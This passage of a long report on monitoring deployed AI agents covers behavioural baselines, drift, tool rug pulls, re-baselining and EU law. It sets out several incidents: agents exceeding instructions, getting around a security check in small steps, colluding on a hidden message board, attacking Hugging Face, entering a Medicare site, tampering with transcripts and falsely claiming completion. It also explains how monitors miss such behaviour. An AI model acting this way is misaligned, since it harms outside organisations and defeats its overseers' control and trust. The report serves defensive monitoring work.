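A change in the mix of tasks can move an average even when the agent handles each task as before. Suppose 90% of invoices are simple and average 5.5 calls each, while 10% are complicated and average 10.5. The overall average is 6. If complicated invoices rise to 40% at month-end, the overall average rises to 7.5, far outside the band of 5.7 to 6.3 calculated earlier for hourly averages. Separate profiles for simple and complicated invoices would show that the average for each type had not changed.

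An agent's behaviour can depend as much on its prompt and surrounding software as on its model. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen. A "gate" first judges whether a task is possible, a planner then sets out the steps, and an executor carries them out. The executor's prompt told it not to question the gate's verdict. The gate wrongly let through seven impossible tasks, and in four of them the executor wrote that the task was impossible but deferred to the gate. The same model scored 82.9 on the OSWorld benchmark in this system and 73.3 in its vendor's own software. An operator who records only the model's name would miss changes to the prompt or software.

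Memory is easier to correct and investigate if it sits outside the model. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on running language models safely, recommends putting new information into a separate store first, because the operator can correct or delete an entry without retraining the model. It recommends changing the model itself less often, and only with regression tests, which check that earlier behaviour still works. If the invoice agent starts looking up one supplier twice, the operator can rerun the session without the stored note and see whether the extra lookup disappears.

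### Changes the provider does not announce

A company that rents a model requests it by name, and the provider may change which version that name refers to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. A two-to-four-week baseline window that included those days would have mixed data from two versions of the model.

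OpenAI's older programming interface returns a code called system_fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration that answered each request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether an operator could rely on it. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 codes across six model names, always with the same prompt, settings and account. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37, for a dated version that users treat as fixed, to 223. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses. Two responses picked at random from the same name would therefore have different codes more than 80% of the time, so an alert on every change of code would be useless.

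These codes are metadata, and OpenAI does not document exactly what they mean. Many of the configurations may behave identically, so operators have to test for changes in behaviour.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a way to do this from outside:

1. Send the model a fixed set of prompts, several times each, for a total of 800 short requests. The answers form a fingerprint.
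2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two answers can be calculated.
3. Repeat the requests every few hours and measure how far the new answers are from the original ones.
4. Shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random and measure the distance again. If few random splits produce a distance as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.
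5. Accumulate the evidence over successive fingerprints with a sequential test related to the betting method described earlier. Once the evidence passes a limit, record a change and use the latest fingerprint as the new reference.

The distance in step 3 is the energy distance, 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|. X and X′ are two old answers to the same prompt, Y and Y′ are two new ones, and E means the average. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that are 1 apart, and the model's share of the first answer falls from 90% to 60%. An old and a new answer then differ 42% of the time, two old answers 18% of the time and two new ones 48% of the time. The energy distance is 2 × 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.48, or 0.18. Subtracting the last two terms keeps a model's ordinary randomness from counting as change, so the distance would be zero if the shares had stayed the same.

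Leshin and colleagues tested the method on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and then making one change. Switching to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, or a compressed copy of the same model showed up in the next fingerprint. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. The invoice agent would handle about 7,500 sessions in those 18 hours.

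The evidence on false alarms is thinner. Each test produced one change event, with none before the change or after its detection, but Leshin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. They also monitored several companies that host the same open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, the version hosted by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's version triggered a change event. That could reflect real instability or a test too sensitive for DeepInfra's equipment. Another provider, Parasail, confirmed that one detected change came from its move to different hardware after a machine failed.

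Hourly fingerprints would add 19,200 short requests a day to the invoice agent's 60,000 tool calls. Taking one every four hours would add only 4,800, but a subtle change like the one in temperature would take three days to detect. The prompts also test only what the model writes, not how the agent uses its tools. A change in the fingerprint is therefore a good reason to replay some test invoices, but not to stop the agent.

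### What a new model does to an old monitor

Kumar and colleagues built a monitor, also called CURA, for their desktop agent. The monitor tracks how much text the agent produces, how often the agent writes phrases such as "try again", how unusual the timing of its actions is, and how the screen changes. It combines these signals in a cumulative sum (CUSUM) and uses successful runs to set the alarm threshold. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it caught 42% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before they ended, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs.

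The researchers then replaced the planner's model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, and left the monitor unchanged. At the same threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. The monitor still ranked runs better than chance, but its AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.828 for the original agent. Part of the increase in false alarms may come from the tasks, because the new planner reran ones that the original agent had failed, and a successful run on a hard task may show more signs of trouble than one on an easy task. The size of the increase is also uncertain because only 23 of those reruns succeeded.

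A comparison with a much smaller agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, shows how differently two agents can fail on the same 361 tasks:

| | Original agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Actions taken | 6,883 | 19,128 |
| Runs in which the agent reported failure | 0 | 142 |
| False claims of completion | 64 of 331 | 118 of 214 |
| AUROC using length alone | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| AUROC using the combined signals | 0.828 | 0.768 |

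The small agent tended to get stuck, returning to the same screens and repeating the same actions, and 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit. The original agent usually stopped earlier and claimed success. Signals of repetition predicted the small agent's failures with AUROCs of about 0.75 but were not among the best predictors of the original agent's failures.

Adding other signals to length improved the monitor for one agent and made it slightly worse for the other. Kumar and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but cannot separate their effects. There were only 113 successful runs of the small agent to learn from, a minority of its runs. An agent that keeps trying also produces unusual screens unrelated to any particular failure.

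The agents differ in more than their models, so this comparison can't show what an ordinary upgrade would do. The total amount of text predicted failure well for both agents, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82, so some signals may remain useful after a change of model even when the best combination does not. But if the invoice agent's old model repeatedly looked up the same supplier when it was in trouble, and its new model makes mistakes in short, confident sessions, a monitor built around repeated lookups would raise fewer alerts. The operator might mistake this for an improvement.

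Monitors that read a model's activations are likely to transfer even less well to a new model, because its activations may not have the same meaning. Gao treats the ageing of monitors after model updates as a separate problem from the ones in his experiments. But he concludes more generally that when the agent, the task or the unit of measurement changes, an old result carries over only under an additional assumption, which someone has to check.

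### Drift without a release

Behaviour can also drift gradually without a new version. Marín and Chaudhary argue that this can happen fast enough to matter within hundreds of operations, based partly on Rath's simulation of 847 agent workflows. They report that drift in the simulation reduced task success by 42% and typically set in after 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114.

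A simulation can show how drift might build up, but the speed of the simulated drift depends on the simulation's assumptions. The invoice agent completes 73 sessions in about ten minutes, so if Rath's figure applied to sessions, the agent would begin to drift about ten minutes into its first day. That is implausible when most sessions start afresh. The figure is more relevant to an agent that works through one long conversation or keeps adding to its memory. For such an agent, it makes sense to measure behaviour by position in the session as well as by date, for example by comparing the hundredth step with the tenth.

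### Tools that change after approval

A new tool changes an agent's behaviour. It also degrades detectors trained on the names of existing tools, as Abbasi and colleagues found when they reduced tool coverage. An existing tool can change too. The invoice agent may call the same supplier lookup at the same point in every session, even after the program behind it starts sending copies of each query to a stranger. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a tool that works as expected until people trust it and is then made malicious.

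*MCPShield* tests new tools and also checks whether their behaviour changes later. It runs each tool in a restricted environment and records effects such as file changes and network connections. It uses an initial set of calls as a baseline and regularly compares a window of recent calls with it. A language model judges whether the difference suggests harmful drift, and the system rejects the tool server if the assessment passes a threshold.

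In a test with 16 kinds of rug pull, the complete system stopped between 79% and 98% of the malicious servers on average, depending on the language model. Test calls before use and the restricted environment stopped most of these. The comparison with past behaviour was applied only to servers that got past both. Based on the published results for each stage, it appears to have caught between 14% and 88% of those, depending on the model. The range is wide partly because only about two to six servers per run got that far.

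The false alarm rates vary just as much. The system wrongly flagged 2% of harmless servers with GPT-4o mini and 29% with Qwen3-235B. Those rates cover the whole system and don't separate out recently updated harmless servers, which a comparison with past behaviour is most likely to flag wrongly. Because models differ, a monitor built on a language model also needs its own version record. If someone upgrades the monitor's model, the number of alerts can jump even though the agent and its tools haven't changed.

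A small window can miss rare misbehaviour. The invoice agent makes about 24,000 supplier lookups a day. If the altered tool contacts an outside address on 3% of them, a window of 200 calls will almost certainly include at least one case. If it does so on 0.1%, or 24 times a day, the window will contain no case 82% of the time. A fixed rule that reports any new network destination would catch the first occurrence at either rate, but the operator must be able to see the tool's network traffic. This is feasible if the tool runs on the company's own machines. If it runs on someone else's server, the operator sees only the requests and replies.

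Changes to a tool's description are easy to detect, but suppliers make them for many innocent reasons, such as a new option, a corrected error or clearer wording. If a company sees 200 changes in a year and one is malicious, an alert on every change has a precision of 0.5%. Such alerts would also miss a supplier that alters the program without changing the description.

When a tool's description changes, an operator should still read the new text and replay some tasks with it, because the agent uses the description to plan. For example, if the supplier lookup's new description recommends checking the record both before and after a payment, the agent may make an extra call in every session even if the program behind the tool is identical. An instruction to include the contents of the agent's mailbox in every request is suspicious whether it appears in a changed description or in the original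 one.

### Building the new baseline

Re-baselining means recomputing the profile and its thresholds after a change. It works best if the operator has prepared for it, because much of the useful evidence comes from comparing the old and new versions while both are available.

Every session needs a label that records the versions of the model, prompt and tools, and the state of the memory. AWS and Sharif both recommend recording deployments, but when two versions run at once, the deployment time doesn't show which one a session used. Suppose half the sessions use the old model, with an average of 6 calls and a standard deviation of 2, and half use the new one, with an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 3. The pooled average is 8.5 and the pooled standard deviation is about 3.6, so a limit three standard deviations above the average is about 19 calls. A session on the old model could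 then make 19 calls, 6.5 standard deviations above its own average, without an alert. Labels let the operator keep a separate profile for each model.

The next step is to replay a fixed set of tasks. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on the same regression set and also on a fresh set that reflects recent changes in the work. They measure the change with

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

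where g is the type of outcome that a version chooses for task x, for example to answer, refuse, ask a person or authorise an action. D is the share of tasks on which the two versions choose differently.

Suppose the operator replays 500 old invoices in a test environment where no money moves. The old version pays 440, declines 20 and sends 40 to a clerk. The new version produces the same totals, but it pays 15 invoices that the old version sent to a clerk, and sends a clerk 15 that the old version paid. D is 30/500, or 6%, although a chart of totals would show no change. The 15 newly paid invoices are the ones to look at first.

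Some of that 6% may be due to chance, so the operator should also run the old version twice on the same invoices and compare the results. If the two runs differ on 5% of invoices, a D of 6% is weak evidence of a change, but if they differ on only 0.5%, the new version almost certainly behaves differently.

Abbas and colleagues point out that D cannot detect a change within one type of outcome. If both versions pay an invoice but the new one pays the wrong account, D counts the outcome as unchanged. A payment agent's replay should therefore also compare the recipient, the amount and the order of calls. A difference can also mean that the new version has corrected the old one's mistake, so D is mainly useful for choosing which cases staff should read. Abbas and colleagues report no experiments with D, and its value will depend on the choice of tasks.

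Rare and dangerous tasks need more than their natural share of the test set. If only 20 of the 500 tasks involve a change of bank details and none of their outcomes differ, the true share of such tasks whose outcomes would differ could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The operator could add a few hundred invented cases of this kind, including fraudulent requests.

Old invoices can't reproduce everything about live work, so the operator should also run the two versions side by side. The operator can give the new version copies of live invoices and record what it would do, without letting it post payments. This is safe, but each simulated payment needs a plausible reply or the session stalls. Alternatively, the operator can let the new version process a random 5% of live invoices and post the payments. Both versions then handle invoices from the same suppliers on the same days, so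 a month-end rush can't be mistaken for an effect of the new model.

At 5%, the new version handles 500 sessions a day. One day is enough to estimate its average number of calls closely, but collecting the 3,330 harmless sessions that Gao's formula requires for a false-positive rate of 0.09% would take nearly a week.

Until then, the operator has to rely partly on temporary limits. It might cap each payment at $1,000, require a clerk's approval for any new account, and block changes of bank details. These limits don't depend on how many calls the new model makes. They take some staff time, so the operator has a reason to remove them one by one as evidence arrives.

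Frequent updates also add statistical risk because, as Gao notes, his confidence level applies to one calibration, not to a series of redeployments. If an operator recalibrates every month and accepts a 5% risk each time that the true false-positive rate exceeds the target, the risk of this happening at least once in a year could be as high as 46%, assuming independent calibrations. Dividing the 5% among the twelve months keeps the yearly risk to at most 5%, but raises the number of sessions needed for each calibration from 3,330 to about 6,090. The invoice agent produces that many in 15 hours at full volume, but an agent that handles fewer sessions would do better with fewer updates.

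### Keeping harmful behaviour out of the baseline

A new baseline describes what the agent now does, whether or not it is acceptable. If the new model skips the supplier lookup in 3% of sessions, 300 payments a day go through without a check, and a learned profile will soon count them as normal. The rule requiring a lookup before each payment should therefore stay in force through every change of model. Staff can change such a rule if they have a reason, but recalculating the statistics should never change it automatically.

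For everything else, somebody who understands the work has to decide which differences are acceptable. The replay helps by giving them specific cases to judge. An accountant can look at 30 changed invoices in an afternoon and say which version of each was right. It would be much harder to tell from the averages alone whether a shift from 6 to 11 calls is good or bad.

Choosing which sessions belong in the baseline is also difficult. CURA learns from successful runs, but an agent's own reports of completion are an unreliable way to identify them. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, 19% of the original agent's claims of completion were false, as were 55% of the small agent's. A baseline built from those claims would contain many failures labelled as successes. The invoice agent's operator could instead use payments that have since matched a bank statement and a supplier's records, but would have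 to wait for those matches.

An attacker can also exploit the changeover, because staff expect strange behaviour after a release and may dismiss a real attack as a quirk of the new model. Marín and Chaudhary worry about a slower version of this, in which an attacker feeds the agent unusual but harmless work until the monitor relaxes its thresholds. The automatic controller in their RiskGate system can therefore only tighten limits or stop the agent.

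Allowing software only to tighten limits is sensible, but someone still needs the authority to loosen them. Otherwise, the invoice agent's switch to a model that averages 11 calls would produce 3,700 alerts a day indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to let the system tighten limits automatically but require a named person to approve any loosening, with the replay results attached. Call limits and payment limits should be loosened in separate decisions, since a new model may need more calls but rarely needs a higher payment limit.

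The old profile and the original test results are worth keeping after the changeover. Leshin and colleagues' system takes the latest fingerprint as its reference after each change. This helps it find the next change but, as with any moving reference, hides how much has changed in total. Ten updates that each change 3% of outcomes could add up to 30%. Replaying the original tasks and comparing the results with those of the first approved version would reveal this. Keeping the old version itself available would be even better, because the operator could return to it, though a provider may withdraw a rented model.

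Kumar and colleagues also advise developers who train their own agents never to train an agent against its monitor, because the agent may learn to avoid the signals the monitor detects without correcting the faults behind them. It could produce less text, avoid phrases such as "try again" and finish sooner, so its next baseline would look excellent even though it made no fewer mistakes.

### When a change counts as a "substantial modification" in EU law

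For some agents, a change in behaviour can also have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

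Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A small shift in which candidates a recruitment agent rejects may therefore have great legal significance even if a large shift in tool calls has none.

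Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants:

- The agent learns each employer's preferred interview times, as its technical documentation says it will. The provider planned this change, so it is not a substantial modification.
- The provider moves to a new model that it had not planned for, and the agent's rankings become markedly less accurate for some groups of applicants. This affects compliance and probably is one.
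- An employer starts using the agent to decide which existing staff to dismiss. If the original assessment covered only recruitment, the purpose has changed.

The Act explicitly says that changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. This gives providers a reason to write down the expected range of behaviour before release, much as a declared profile does. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

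Gradual drift is harder to classify because there may be no single moment when anyone changed anything. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification is particularly hard to draw for agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents or changes in their behaviour during use. There is therefore no official limit on drift, and a statistical threshold can't determine whether an agent has been substantially modified. Versioned profiles and replay results would at least give a provider evidence of what changed and when.

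Unannounced updates by a model's supplier complicate this further. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the system around it are regulated separately, and the two companies may have different duties. A recruitment firm that rents its model can't assume that the supplier's compliance covers its agent, and it has good reason to test for unannounced changes.

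*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The invoice agent is probably outside the high-risk category, since paying suppliers is not one of the listed uses. That could change without any new model or tool. If the company began using the agent's payment records to decide which self-employed tradespeople deserve credit, the agent would be helping to assess people's creditworthiness, which is a listed use. It might still use the same tools, in the same order and at the same rate as before.

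## What monitoring of deployed agents has caught and missed

Benchmarks can show how a detector fails, but not how many alerts it would raise on a company's real work. Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, reported that its reviewers examined 610 sessions that a detector had flagged in a snapshot of internal data and confirmed 21 detections.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
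|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was 3.4%, and would be 8% if every candidate and unresolved case turned out to be harmful. TraceAegis had a precision of 97%, but about half of its test traces were abnormal.

Checking alerts can be worth the cost even at a precision of 3.4%. At the 20 minutes and $20 per alert assumed earlier for the invoice agent, checking 610 sessions would take about 203 hours and cost $12,200, or roughly $580 per confirmed case. That is cheap if a missed case costs $5,000. However, some of Snowflake's confirmed cases were blocked attempts, which are less valuable to find.

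The detector works in five steps:

1. Software removes identities and other sensitive details from the session's record. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the session fails, and the model receives none of it.
2. The software puts the events in order and splits long sessions into overlapping pieces.
3. A triage stage selects the items that need a closer look.
4. A separate stage judges those items, and the software combines the findings into one result per session.
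5. A reviewer confirms the detection, marks the activity as legitimate or asks for more context, and has to give a reason.

If the model returns an error or an unreadable answer, the detector records a failure instead of counting the session as harmless. Any operator would benefit from doing the same, because otherwise a broken monitor looks the same as one that has found nothing harmful.

Most of the false alerts came from security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of system logs and code optimisation. These jobs involve the same actions as an attack. An engineer who wants to know which accounts can read a payroll table runs much the same queries as an attacker with a stolen login. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good way to tell legitimate work from an attack. Reviewers needed to know who had set the objective, whether the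 work stayed within its authorised limits and whether it had any real effect.

Snowflake built the detector to catch people who misuse agents, but the confirmed cases also included agents that exceeded their instructions. The company warns that the counts do not measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions, the reviewers applied a conservative standard and 26 cases remained open.

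It also mentions 98.2% accuracy for some fast models but does not describe the test. A monitor that never raised an alert on the invoice agent would be 99.9% accurate.

### What context changed

In another report, Snowflake describes a two-stage system that covers both misuse and agents that overstep. A small model screens every session and discards those it classifies as harmless. A stronger model then assesses the rest using extra context, such as the person's role and permissions.

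Snowflake tried this for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from people who test security by attacking systems. The system initially found risky activity by every tester. Once it took their authorised scope into account, it raised no alerts.

A separate trial covered about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff, and the system flagged three people. One person's agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were developing software in a way that resembled mapping a network.

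The trial's rate of one correct alert in three can't be compared with the earlier review's 21 in 610, because the trial counted people, the review counted sessions, and the staff and system were different. The result for the security testers is better evidence that context removes false alerts, but it doesn't show whether the system would still catch a tester who went beyond the agreed scope, or a thief using a tester's account. Snowflake reports no tests with planted cases of either kind, and a system that ignored security testers completely would also have raised no alerts about them.

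Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 agent sessions a day and says the system flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which is fewer than 36 a day. The same rate on the invoice agent would produce up to 20 alerts a day, close to the 18 its team can check. Snowflake doesn't report how many of the daily flags are correct.

### What a review of alerts cannot measure

Reviewing flagged sessions measures precision but not recall. Reviewers in the first report would have seen the same 610 flagged sessions whether the detector had missed 21 harmful sessions, for a recall of 50%, or 189, for a recall of 10%.

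To find the harmful sessions a detector missed, someone has to review sessions it passed. If 0.1% of those are harmful, a random sample needs about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Testing with planted attacks takes less time but finds only the kinds of miss that someone thought to test for.

In the trials of the two-stage system, Snowflake had three language models review every session, including those the system had cleared, and sent the sessions the models classified differently to people. This is a sensible way to limit human review, but the models may make the same mistakes, and no person sees a session that all three misclassify as harmless. Snowflake does not report how many of the system's misses this review found.

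### How AI companies monitor their own agents

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research, often with newer models and fewer restrictions than customers get. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how one such model led the company to change its monitoring.

OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one task, the model was told to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After an hour of trying, the model posted them there. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the result and used it. In another task, the model got around a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

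OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. ORBIT's simple judge scores each message and tool call separately, so it would have had little chance of catching the second task.

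Leaving the decision to the user makes sense when the agent has misunderstood its task. It doesn't help against the misuse that Snowflake's first detector was built to catch, because there the user is the one misusing the agent. Even an honest user may decide badly because they are too keen to see the task finished.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and staff judged all the missed ones low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and it notes that the model didn't necessarily misbehave again in each replay, so a replay without an alert is not always a miss.

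The severity ratings are debatable. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model could reach on a machine, but it timed out before it ran. Snowflake's one confirmed case in the engineering trial was an agent that terminated a process for other people, so the main difference between the two may have been luck. A monitor's test should probably grade an action by what it would have done if it had run.

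OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still tuning it to interrupt people less often, but didn't say in the post how often interruptions occurred.

These efforts had focused on staff who used coding agents. Research workloads, such as training runs and tests of new models, got less attention, and the worst incident of the summer began there. OpenAI has since expanded monitoring, aiming to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. As in Google's staged service,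 the investigators can catch only what the classifiers forward.

OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In Snowflake's review, this rule would have paused all 26 unresolved sessions, plus any of the 561 legitimate ones that took more than half an hour to clear. Such pauses would be very disruptive for ordinary office work but reasonable for an agent that is testing ways to break into computers.

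Comparable figures from other companies are hard to find. The broadest outside review is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR received non-public information about how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use and monitor agents internally. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not to make them very robust. The report's summary contains no alert counts, false-alarm rates or detection rates. Companies could also redact information or leave the exercise without anyone being told, so even fuller figures might have left out the worst performer.

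### Two incidents and how they came to light

Two incidents in 2026 have public timelines detailed enough to show what detection missed. In both, OpenAI's agents gained access to another organisation's systems while working on internal tests or research tasks.

The larger incident was an attack in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

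In the other, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access in June to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the site holds aggregated data and no individual medical histories, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

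| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics site |
|---|---|---|
| Access took place | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Earlier alerts at OpenAI | 27 June and 5 July | None reported |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, on 11 August |
| What alerted OpenAI | Unusual calls to identity services, then matching stolen credentials | A review of past activity |
| OpenAI made the connection | 20 July | 11 August |
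| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September by the Australian government |

The 11 August date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's statement and press reports, dates the discovery to mid-August.

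Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, according to Jose and Thomas.

No monitor at OpenAI identified either incident while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about unusual calls to identity services, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating these calls, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

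OpenAI also discovered the June Medicare access because the Hugging Face attack led it to review its earlier training and evaluation activity. Without the attack, the access might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The Australian government's own systems had not detected it either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

### Alerts that nobody acted on in time

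OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. It lists several earlier signs:

- **Around 26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security tool detected a port sweep, which is a search for open network services. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run and found that they were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
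- **5 July.** Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had brought down an internal service. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked credentials and made repairs.
- **7 July.** Cyber tests resumed. The agents were back on the public internet the next day.

The first alert came two weeks before the attack and was correct, and responders identified its cause. They appear to have treated the agents' sweep of OpenAI's network as part of a test in which agents were supposed to attack things. That explanation was partly right but misleading, because the agents had permission to attack an assigned program, not to search the network.

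Information also failed to reach the people who could have combined it. One team knew of a message board in May and responders knew of one in June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. AWS's advice to collect security findings and anomaly alarms in one console might have helped if someone had entered the May sighting as an alert.

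OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but weak evidence that the monitor works, because OpenAI knew by then what to look for and says that hindsight had improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged that week. Snowflake's review of 610 sessions does count false alerts, but not misses.

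To help, a page would also have had to lead to a different decision from the one made on 27 June. OpenAI's new rule about pausing when in doubt addresses that problem directly and may matter more than the new monitor.

METR can't settle these questions because its review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies, and it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

### Would a profile have flagged them?

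The answers here are inferences from the published dates and signals.

A declared profile of one internal service would probably have given the earliest warning of the Hugging Face attack. The agents communicated through this service, which was meant to supply them with software packages. OpenAI dates the first file that agents wrote there to 20 April, 82 days before the attack began. A rule that agents could fetch packages but not write files would have raised an alert that day, though people might have ignored an alert about a single file. A check of permissions alone would have found nothing wrong, because the agents' shared login allowed them to post messages on the original board without exploiting any flaw.

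A learned profile of each agent would have been less useful. The 70,000 messages came from 1,200 agents over five days, or about 58 per agent, which may be unremarkable for an agent that runs commands constantly. The service as a whole carried more than 500 messages an hour when it should have carried none. This case suggests that operators, who tend to profile agents, should also profile the systems that agents share. Similarly, if the invoice agents began leaving notes for each other in the supplier database, the change would be easier to see in the database's records than in any one agent's.

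The result of comparing these agents with their peers would have depended on which peers were chosen. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 on the message board would have stood out among all of them, but they would have looked more ordinary among agents with tasks that nobody could solve.

Profiles also depend on accurate records. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified parts, where the recorded command was not the one that ran. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, a monitor should take its data from a source the agent cannot alter.

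An agent gathering public statistics normally reads pages and downloads files, but TechRadar reports that the agent on the Medicare site wrote files to an internal server. If a declared profile had allowed the agent only to read from outside sites, a monitor that could see what its requests did would have flagged the writes. Albanese also said that the site had repeatedly refused the agent. A run of refusals followed by success is worth an alert for both the agent's operator and the site's owner, and the owner could have looked for this pattern without knowing that the visitor was an AI agent. But refusals are common on the web, where pages move and logins expire, so an alert based only on the number of refusals would produce many false alarms.

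The GitHub post is the simplest case. The instructions named Slack as the only destination, so a rule written for that task would have flagged any attempt to post elsewhere. A learned profile might have flagged the hour of failed attempts, since OpenAI's earlier models gave up at that point. But it would also have flagged much of the model's legitimate work, because OpenAI had built the model to keep trying.

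### Why a test environment is hard to profile

Port sweeps and attempts to exploit software are expected in a cyber security test, so an alert that would be alarming in the accounts department is easy to explain as innocent. On 27 June staff had such an explanation, and it was true. In Snowflake's trial with security testers, context removed every alert, which shows why these explanations are attractive. But the context has to specify which program the agent may attack and on which machine, so that it doesn't also excuse a sweep of the network. Just knowing that the agent is taking a security test would excuse almost anything.

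Tasks can also cause unusual behaviour. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and researchers believe some of these are impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to reach the board. Operators could therefore remove impossible tasks and more closely watch any session that has run for a long time without progress.

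Test environments also lack a stable baseline. Training is meant to change a model's behaviour, so last week's sessions may come from what is effectively a different agent. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing of the environment increased as training progressed. A rolling baseline would have risen with the probing and hidden much of the increase.

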